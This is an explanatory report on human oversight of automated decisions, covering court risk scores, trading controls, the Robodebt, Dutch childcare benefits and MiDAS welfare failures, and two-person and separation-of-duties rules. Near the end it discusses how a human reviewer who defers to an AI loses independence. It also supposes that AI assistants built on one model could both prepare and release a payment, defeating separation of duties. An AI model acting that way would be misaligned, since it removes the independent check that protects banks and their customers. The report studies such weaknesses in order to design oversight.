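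Loomis lost largely because the judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Such a statement is hard to test, even if it is sincere, because a judge who has seen "high risk" cannot forget it. The SCHUFA judges could rely on a pattern across many loans, but a single sentence provides none. A court system could create one by comparing the sentences judges impose with and without seeing the scores. The French rule of 1978 avoids the problem by forbidding judges to base the decision on the profile at all, though they then lose any information it might contain.

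In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judgment in which Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions. Padilla had ruled that a health insurer could not charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. The court found no violation of due process because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot.

The court nevertheless ruled that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must disclose their use of it and verify its output. It ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, which came out that December. The timing test is clear in principle, but applying it depends mainly on the judge's own account, and a judge who consulted a chatbot before reasoning through the case has a reason to misreport the order.

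China's Supreme People's Court set the firmest rule in a December 2022 opinion, which bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges. The ban applies however far the technology advances, so it is permanent in Weizenbaum's sense. Courts may use AI output only as a reference, judges remain responsible for the decision, and users may stop using the AI at any time. The EU's AI Act takes a similar position in a recital, which states that final judicial decision-making must remain "human-driven".

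Chinese judges may nevertheless be under pressure to follow AI advice. A few months before the opinion, the *South China Morning Post* reported an official's account that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing any rejection of its advice. Written explanations can improve judgments, but requiring them only for disagreement gives a judge with a long queue of cases a reason to agree with the AI.

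### Why machines may trade

In trading, software routinely decides to buy and sell, and no major market requires a person to approve each order. American regulators instead require automatic checks. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have systems that check every order before sending it. These systems must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size appears mistaken. The broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

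The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost control of its software. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician had copied a new program to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new program reused the signal that switched that function on. The old function no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

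In 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders that went through the faulty server. Employees tried to fix the fault by removing the new program from the other seven servers, which made those servers malfunction too. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

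According to the SEC's 2013 order, the account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule. The EU has since required trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and to monitor their trading with alerts that arrive within five seconds.

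Speed is one reason regulators accept machine decisions in trading. A person approving Knight's 4 million trades at one a second would have needed 46 days. Speed also matters in some decisions about individuals, such as when a bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment without waiting for an employee. Lawmakers have allowed for this. The GDPR's recitals permit laws that authorise automated fraud monitoring, and the AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk credit category.

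A more important reason is that buying or selling shares does not involve judging anybody. Article 22 protects people from having a machine assess their reliability, health or behaviour, and the seller of a share has no claim to individual consideration from the buyer. Trading harm is also easy to measure, because gains and losses are both in money and a firm can add them up and stop at a fixed total. A court cannot offset a wrongful prison sentence with a lenient one, and a patient denied surgery gains nothing when the insurer approves someone else's.

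The firm that chooses the trading software usually bears most of the loss if the software fails, which gives the firm a reason to set the limits carefully. But a fault can also spread losses to others in the market, so exchanges have their own automatic halts. Cancelling trades afterwards provides only limited protection. After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks.

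In trading, people must still decide the size of the limits, but not each order. Lenders and insurers could add such limits to their existing rules, because Article 22 and the American insurance laws deal with one person at a time and provide no way to detect a fault that affects thousands. Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 applications a day and normally refuses 200. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 13 in either direction. If refusals reached 300, something would almost certainly have changed, and an automatic stop could hold them until a person found the cause. The stop would not catch a model that had been unfair from its first day, because that model's refusal rate would never jump.

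## What happened after automated government decisions went wrong?

Governments have already automated decisions about individuals on a large scale, mostly in welfare, and three of those systems failed badly. Australia's Robodebt led to a royal commission, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a cabinet, and Michigan's MiDAS led to a class-action settlement. People played a different part in each case, though campaigners often cite all three as proof that a person must decide. Australia removed the officers who checked the evidence, Michigan let a computer run the process from suspicion to penalty, and in the Netherlands officials made the decisions themselves.

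### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. By law, many benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office mainly had yearly pay totals from employers. The system divided the yearly pay evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than what the person had reported, the system calculated a debt.

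Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then stopped working. For the second half she claimed A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reported no income. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. If that income would have cancelled her benefit, the system bills her for all 13 payments, or A$7,150, though she owes nothing.

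Before the scheme, a compliance officer who noticed a mismatch would normally investigate it, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The new system wrote to the recipient instead. People had to explain discrepancies from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and if they could not, the system used the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond because of disability or distress. The agency passed some debts to private collectors.

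Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The prime minister's office uses a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

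Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints, and members of the appeals tribunal then began striking down individual debts. The agency accepted each ruling without appealing, so no higher court had to rule on the method, and the scheme kept running. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

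In 2020 the Australian government cut the affected Robodebt debts to zero and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Only A$112 million of that was compensation, and the rest was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

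The commission made 57 recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and 17.2 for a body to monitor and audit them. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and summarized the responses in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025), published in August 2025. In July 2026 it assigned the attorney-general to develop the framework, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026).

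Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review in federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own version (Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026)). More than three years after the commission reported, the government had still not implemented its main recommendation on automation.

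Meanwhile, the government has continued to automate decisions. UTS (2026) criticised a bill on the national disability scheme for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. In October 2026 the employment department announced that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to follow social security policy. The department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

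### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare allowance in monthly advances and settles the amount later. From 2013, its benefits service used a model, trained on past cases, that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor, and that this was discriminatory.

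Officials decided what happened to the people the model selected for checks, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewing official received no information about why an application had scored high. Many victims were identified without the model. After tip-offs about particular childcare agencies, investigators treated all the agencies' customers as suspects and stopped their payments.

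The penalties were extreme because officials read the law as all or nothing. A parent who failed to prove a few hundred euros of her own contribution could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often more than €10,000. The service also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent, and then refused them an affordable payment plan. Families lost their homes and jobs. Statistics Netherlands later found that the authorities had placed more than 1,600 children of victims in care, though it could not tell how many placements the debts had caused.

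From 2014, Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, pursued the case for a group of parents. The national ombudsman criticised the service in 2017, and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the service, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors set the memo aside. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described what had happened as "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month. Palmen is now the junior finance minister in charge of the compensation.

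Repaying the parents has itself required a large human review. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a record of Palmen's answers to the Dutch lower house, the state had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, out of about 70,000 parents who applied. Each received at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, of which just over €1.7 billion went on this basic compensation.

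Caseworkers made errors in both directions. A quick first test turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, a third of all those recognised. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 others (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). Palmen rejects that figure in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records show that the service sent letters but not how parents responded. She has also refused to reopen the cases, so the true number will probably stay unknown.

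Handling victims' cases individually has also been slow. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. Palmen wrote that one route for claiming further damages would have taken another ten to twenty years without intervention. The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to questions put to the government by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

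Dutch reforms have dealt more with how people are selected for checks and with transparency than with who signs the decisions. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which it had upheld for years. The service stopped using the risk model in 2020. In 2022 the lower house passed a motion demanding a human rights assessment before any public body uses an algorithm to judge people, but the motion is not legally binding.

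In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms. Ministers promised to make registration compulsory, but it was not legally required at first. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems and had registered only 5% of them. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), the monthly benefit payments are still always advances, so a family can still end up owing money back.

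### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to people claiming unemployment benefits in October 2013. It checked their claims for signs of fraud, including claims from the previous six years. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed logic trees. Without human involvement, it could flag a discrepancy, send a questionnaire, decide that the claimant had committed fraud, issue the notice and start collecting the money.

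The questionnaire asked, for instance, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but it did not explain why the claimant was under suspicion. Some questionnaires were never sent, and others went to online accounts that people no longer used. The program treated claimants as guilty of fraud if they did not reply or if they ticked certain answers, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw. The state could then demand several times the original sum and take it from wages and tax refunds.

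MiDAS also averaged wages. Employers reported them by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden a job.

Claimants and their lawyers brought the problem into the open through lawsuits in 2015, and the agency stopped computer-only fraud findings that August. A first state review found that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases it examined, and Representative Sander Levin called for a review of the rest, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full results appeared in August 2017 in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency had re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

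| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 44,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings in all. According to the agency, most of those claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which carried the heavy penalty.

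Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $20.8 million. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge there gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified (Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), for an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees. The state put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves.

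At the end of 2016, Michigan also enacted a law that reserves fraud findings for humans. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) bars the state unemployment agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and independently conclude that the person acted intentionally. A court agreement in early 2017 added safeguards on notice and time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

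A later settlement over pandemic benefits went further by barring the agency from collecting an overpayment until the claimant has exhausted all rights to protest and appeal and has had a chance to request a waiver, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025). Of the three governments, Michigan's has done the most to turn its promises into binding rules, perhaps because claimants kept suing it.

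### Would a caseworker have caught the error?

In Michigan, findings that went to an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed, but the two reversal rates don't establish how much investigators reduced errors. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so they may have received the clearer ones. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, leaving out every accusation that an investigator dropped, so investigators may have prevented more errors than the figures show.

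The reasons for the reversals are more informative. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the findings in which staff had taken some part, and reversed 6,872 of them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the causes, from which the approximate case numbers follow:

| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share | Cases |
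|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| It reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 |
| The appeals body had returned the case | 0.5% | 35 |

In nearly 5,000 cases, staff took part and the averaging error still got through, probably because averaging was the agency's practice and a conscientious employee who followed the rules would make the same mistake as the computer. Averaging stopped being a ground for fraud findings when the US Department of Labor disallowed it. More careful work on individual files could have prevented some of the other errors, especially the 15% that the agency discovered once it reached the claimant.

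Robodebt's averaging was the same kind of fault. An officer who obtained the student's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. The old procedure protected people because it relied on such records. The agency later gave recipients more help from staff but still averaged their income if they could not produce records. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed the error and warned the head of her department in 2017 that the system was raising false debts, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Taylor and the tribunal members who struck down individual debts could judge single cases but could not change the rule.

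Biased selection is harder for a caseworker to see, because each file may look fine on its own. Suppose 10,000 citizens and 10,000 foreign residents claim an allowance, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. A biased model sends staff 200 of the citizens' files and 800 of the foreign residents' files. Staff review them without making any mistakes and find 10 errors among the citizens and 40 among the foreign residents. Foreign residents therefore receive 80% of the penalties, although they made only half of the errors. If the service trains the next model on those results, they will seem to confirm that foreign residents make four times as many mistakes.

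A caseworker who sees only the flagged files can't tell whether the system makes more errors for some groups than for others. That requires checking a random sample of files from each group and comparing the error rates. Removing nationality from the data doesn't solve the problem either. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, chose students for home visits using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Inspectors visited in person, but DUO still selected students with a migrant background far too often. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

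When the burden of proof is reversed, the citizen must prove innocence, and the agency wins if evidence is missing. A caseworker can soften this rule by telephoning someone who has not replied or by asking the employer, but must treat silence as guilt if the rules require it. The Dutch case shows how harshly officials can act under such rules. The state's criteria for deciding who counts as a victim of biased treatment include stopping an allowance without an individual assessment, failing to ask for a missing document, and cutting the allowance for the slightest irregularity, all of which officials could do without a computer.

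The strongest argument for requiring a person to decide each case is that people work slowly, which limits the damage from a bad rule even if they never question it. Before Robodebt, the welfare agency Centrelink carried out about 20,000 debt checks a year. At the scheme's height, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, raising debts against 400,000 people would have taken around 20 years, and far fewer people would have been harmed by the time of the tribunal rulings and newspaper stories. A weekly cap on cases would limit the damage in the same way without implying that a person examines each one, but it would also delay the recovery of genuine debts.

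### Four kinds of reform

Reformers in the three places tried, or at least proposed, four remedies. None of them would have caught every fault:

| Reform | Unlawful rule | Biased selection | Reversed burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | Seldom, if staff must apply the rule | No | Partly, if staff must gather the evidence |
| A person reviews on appeal | In that case, unless the ruling binds the agency generally | Seldom | Partly, for those who appeal |
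| Independent reviewers test the rule before use | Yes, if they can stop it | Yes, with a random sample | Yes |
| The agency tells the people affected | Only if someone then challenges it | Only with figures for whole groups | Partly, if the notice gives the evidence |

Michigan relies most on the first remedy. Its law suits accusations of fraud, because fraud depends on intent, which a computer can't establish by comparing two figures. The law is less suited to finding errors in the figures. A similar law would have changed little in the Netherlands, because officials were already making the decisions. For the same reason, the limits on "solely" automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR would have done little to help most of those parents.

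Appeals reach too few people. Michigan resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS years through appeals, while 62,784 were never appealed, so appeals checked only about 7% of the findings. The agency later found that 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong. Some people who did not appeal had never seen the accusation. Relying on people to object, as Britain's new rules on automated decisions largely do, would have left about 44,000 wrongful findings in place.

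Even a successful appeal may not lead to a human decision. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some newer Australian assessments can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the fault is in the system's rules, the second decision will probably be the same. Language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints offices, according to *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026). Appeals also depend on judges being willing to question the rule. The Dutch judges who upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years had the authority to reject it.

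Reviewing the rule before use is the only remedy that could have stopped all three faults early. Ben Green has argued that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. Such a review need not be expensive. Centrelink would have found its error within weeks if it had compared 500 averaged debts with real payslips. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) likewise advise American benefits agencies to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and to involve current recipients in its design. They still want people involved in individual decisions, but they admit that research has not firmly established which kinds of oversight work in benefits.

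But a review does little good if officials can ignore it. Australia's government lawyers examined averaging before Robodebt began and reached the right conclusion, but officials went ahead anyway. The reviewer therefore needs the power to block a system, or at least to publish an objection. The audit body that the Australian commission proposed could have such powers, if the government creates it. The commission also found that some officials misled the ombudsman about Robodebt. A bill that Mark Dreyfus introduced as attorney-general would make it an offence for agencies to withhold reasonable assistance from the ombudsman, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The bill would help investigations that have already begun, but it would not require anyone to test a system before launch.

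Telling people is the cheapest remedy, but a notice has to contain enough for the recipient to spot the mistake. If the letter to the student had read "we assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight from July to June", she could have answered it in one sentence. The Michigan questionnaire gave no reason, so innocent recipients had nothing to rebut. A public register lets journalists, lawyers and researchers look for patterns that no single claimant would notice, but only if agencies fill it in. The Dutch register listed 5% of systems in 2024, so a lawyer who searched it would usually have found nothing about the system that had flagged her client.

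## What can two-person rules, separation of duties and pilot-in-command authority teach?

Adding a reviewer does little good if the reviewer repeats the first person's mistake, as many of Michigan's investigators did. Nuclear forces, banks and airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, though they worried about careless, corrupt or confused people rather than machines. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out an action. Separation of duties splits a task so that no one can both start and approve it. Pilot-in-command authority gives one person the final say and responsibility for the result.

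### How each rule works

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Each base marks "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". They must stop and report any such act. A lone person who has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon breaks the rule, even without touching anything.

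Hardware enforces many of the limits on using nuclear weapons. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, launching a Minuteman missile required two officers to take keys from a safe and turn them in unison, in switches 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a missile crew cannot launch without a code from outside. Some weapons also have permissive action links, which are locks that prevent arming until someone enters the right code.

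These safeguards govern only how crews carry out an order. The president alone may authorise a nuclear strike, and no second person has to agree. A crew that authenticates an order cannot tell whether the president relied on a faulty warning.

In a bank, one employee typically enters a payment and another releases it. The bank's software enforces the split by blocking the same login from doing both. Accountants similarly divide work so that the person who adds a supplier to the books cannot also pay its invoices. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. The Air Force likewise stores its tamper-evident seals with people who do not install them.

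Under the American rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may then ask for a written report. Another rule gives airline captains authority over the rest of the crew "without limitation" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, but in flight the captain's authority depends mainly on being able to reach the controls.

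### When one approver copies the other

The case for a second approver depends on simple arithmetic. If two people each err in 1% of cases, and their errors are independent, both err in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%. But if the second person simply copies the first in a share *c* of cases, the joint error rate becomes

0.01 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01).

If copying occurs in 20% of cases, the rate is 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.21%, roughly twenty times the rate without copying.

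| Share of cases in which the second person copies | Joint error rate | Errors in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 595 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 2,080 |
| 50% | 0.51% | 5,050 |
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 |

A second check loses most of its benefit if the checker even occasionally copies the first person's decision. A supervisor who approves one request in 20 without checking it lets through six times as many errors as one who checks them all.

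People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $8 million in interest, but sent them almost $900 million. One contractor entered the payment, a second checked it and a Citibank manager approved it. They needed to fill in three boxes in the software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank. All three people believed one box was enough, so a fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

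The same formula applies when an AI is the first approver. Suppose that the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, a tenth as often as a person, and that a human reviewer copies it in 90% of cases. The joint error rate is then about 0.09%, nine times the rate of two people who judge independently. To match those two people, the reviewer would have to copy the AI in no more than about 9% of cases. Organisations are likely to find this hard, because a reviewer has little reason to doubt a system that is right 999 times in 1,000.

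Two human approvers may also read the same AI summary. If the summary omits a decisive fact in 0.5% of cases, and both people then approve wrongly, their joint error rate is at least 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% rate for independent approvers. Reading the summary more carefully or adding a third reader would not bring the rate below 0.5%.

Replacing the second person with another AI does not restore independence either. Two copies of one model amount to a single approver, and the trading experiments of Ross and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may also err together. The danger is greater with deliberate wrongdoing, which the two-person rule exists to prevent. An employee who can edit the instructions of the AI that checks payments effectively controls both approvals.

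Adding a second approver, even an independent one, blocks more sound requests. If each person wrongly rejects 2% of sound requests, requiring both to agree blocks about 4% of them. That is tolerable for a missile launch, but less so for a hospital's drug orders, where a blocked request can also do harm.

### Six warheads nobody looked for

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The plane was supposed to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had swapped one set of six missiles for another in the movement plan but had not updated the documents that crews used every day, which still listed a set with warheads.

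Four groups should each have checked the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed them, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. If each had independently missed the warheads 1% of the time, all four would have missed them once in 100 million flights. But they all expected unarmed missiles. The towing crew did not inspect the load, and the navigator checked only the right wing, where the missiles were unarmed, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the bomber then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a ground crew came to unload it. That crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

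The Board traced the failure to shortcuts. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, and nobody was to do anything else in the building until it was complete. To save time, crews had started hooking up the trailer during the check. Staff had once used orange cones and placards on several sides to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Crews no longer signed a form listing serial numbers each time they handed over a bomber's weapons, although missile crews still did so for their own warheads. Some people did not think "verify" required them to look.

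The rule failed even though plenty of people were present. Its procedures depended on people expecting that something might be wrong, and the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which the defence secretary appointed the next year, found a "serious erosion" of expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. The coded controls did not depend on such expectations, because bomber crews need an authorisation code from outside to use a nuclear weapon. The aircrew could not have fired the missiles even if they had discovered what they were carrying.

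### The man who ran both halves of the office

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because one employee could both make trades and record them. Nick Leeson ran the trading floor of its Singapore futures business and also the back office, which settled the trades and kept the accounts. He hid his losses in account 88888 and made ever larger bets to win the money back. Managers in London kept sending cash to cover what they thought were clients' positions. The loss reached £827 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

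Separation of duties would have exposed the losses early, because an independent clerk would have asked who owned account 88888. Barings' internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both trading and the back office, and they recommended that somebody else run the back office. Managers left him in charge of both, partly because his reported profits were so large.

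A company could recreate Leeson's position by giving an AI agent too many permissions. Suppose a clerk's AI assistant prepares a payment and a supervisor's AI assistant releases it, both using the same model. The bank's software records two logins and accepts the payment, even though one system both prepared and released it. Each employee has delegated only a routine step. Permissions therefore need to identify both the system that acts and the person it acts for.

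### Who prevails when the human and the machine disagree?

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed less than a minute before impact and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out that the instructions conflicted, but the crew obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

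In the fatal collision over Überlingen, each crew had a pilot in command with full legal authority, but the international rules did not make clear whether the controller or the collision-avoidance system should prevail. Regulators later explicitly required pilots to follow the system even if a controller says otherwise. The system is the better authority in this narrow task because its instructions take into account what the other aircraft has been told, which the controller does not know. A general rule that humans always prevail would require pilots to follow the controller instead, as one crew did before the collision.

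Staffing also played a part. The Zurich controller was handling two workstations alone that night because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years when traffic was light. Maintenance work on the computers had disabled a visual warning of approaching conflicts, and the main telephone line was out of service. The colleague's absence did more damage because these technical backups were unavailable at the same time.

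In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had formal authority but could not use it effectively. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the wing was close to losing lift. The software relied on only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor that MCAS used, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

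Under a rule like 14 CFR 91.3, the captains remained responsible for aircraft with software they did not know about. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

The redesign limited the authority of the MCAS software. It now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and can never push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the controls. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes did more for the captain's authority than restating the law could have, because the pilots can now use that authority.

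### Pressure to fly with fewer pilots

Airlines fly large passenger jets with at least two pilots, who check each other's work. To reduce the number of pilots that long-haul flights need, manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is as safe.

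One obstacle is sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator experiments, the resting pilot was supposed to stay out of all decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow. A lone pilot facing a sudden problem might therefore have no effective help for 15 minutes or more, or get help from someone who is not yet thinking clearly.

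The lone pilot might also fall ill. In one simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. A co-pilot can spot odd behaviour, sweating or a change of skin colour, and can ask questions. Rutten and colleagues found that cameras and other sensors were not yet as reliable, especially when the illness was subtle.

They found no technical or procedural substitute for cross-checking either. Software could check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot would have to check most of their own judgments. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned.

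Some results were favourable. The pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out, and few pilots took part in that experiment. Manufacturers had also withheld details of the equipment they planned to offer. The study therefore shows that the case for fewer pilots is unproven, but it does not rule out that future cockpits could make smaller crews safe.

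*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027. EASA now plans to develop the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots, and to consider other arrangements only if data from normal flights show a safety benefit. This is a good model for AI elsewhere. The AI first joins the existing team as an extra check, and its record there determines whether removing a person is considered. EASA is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

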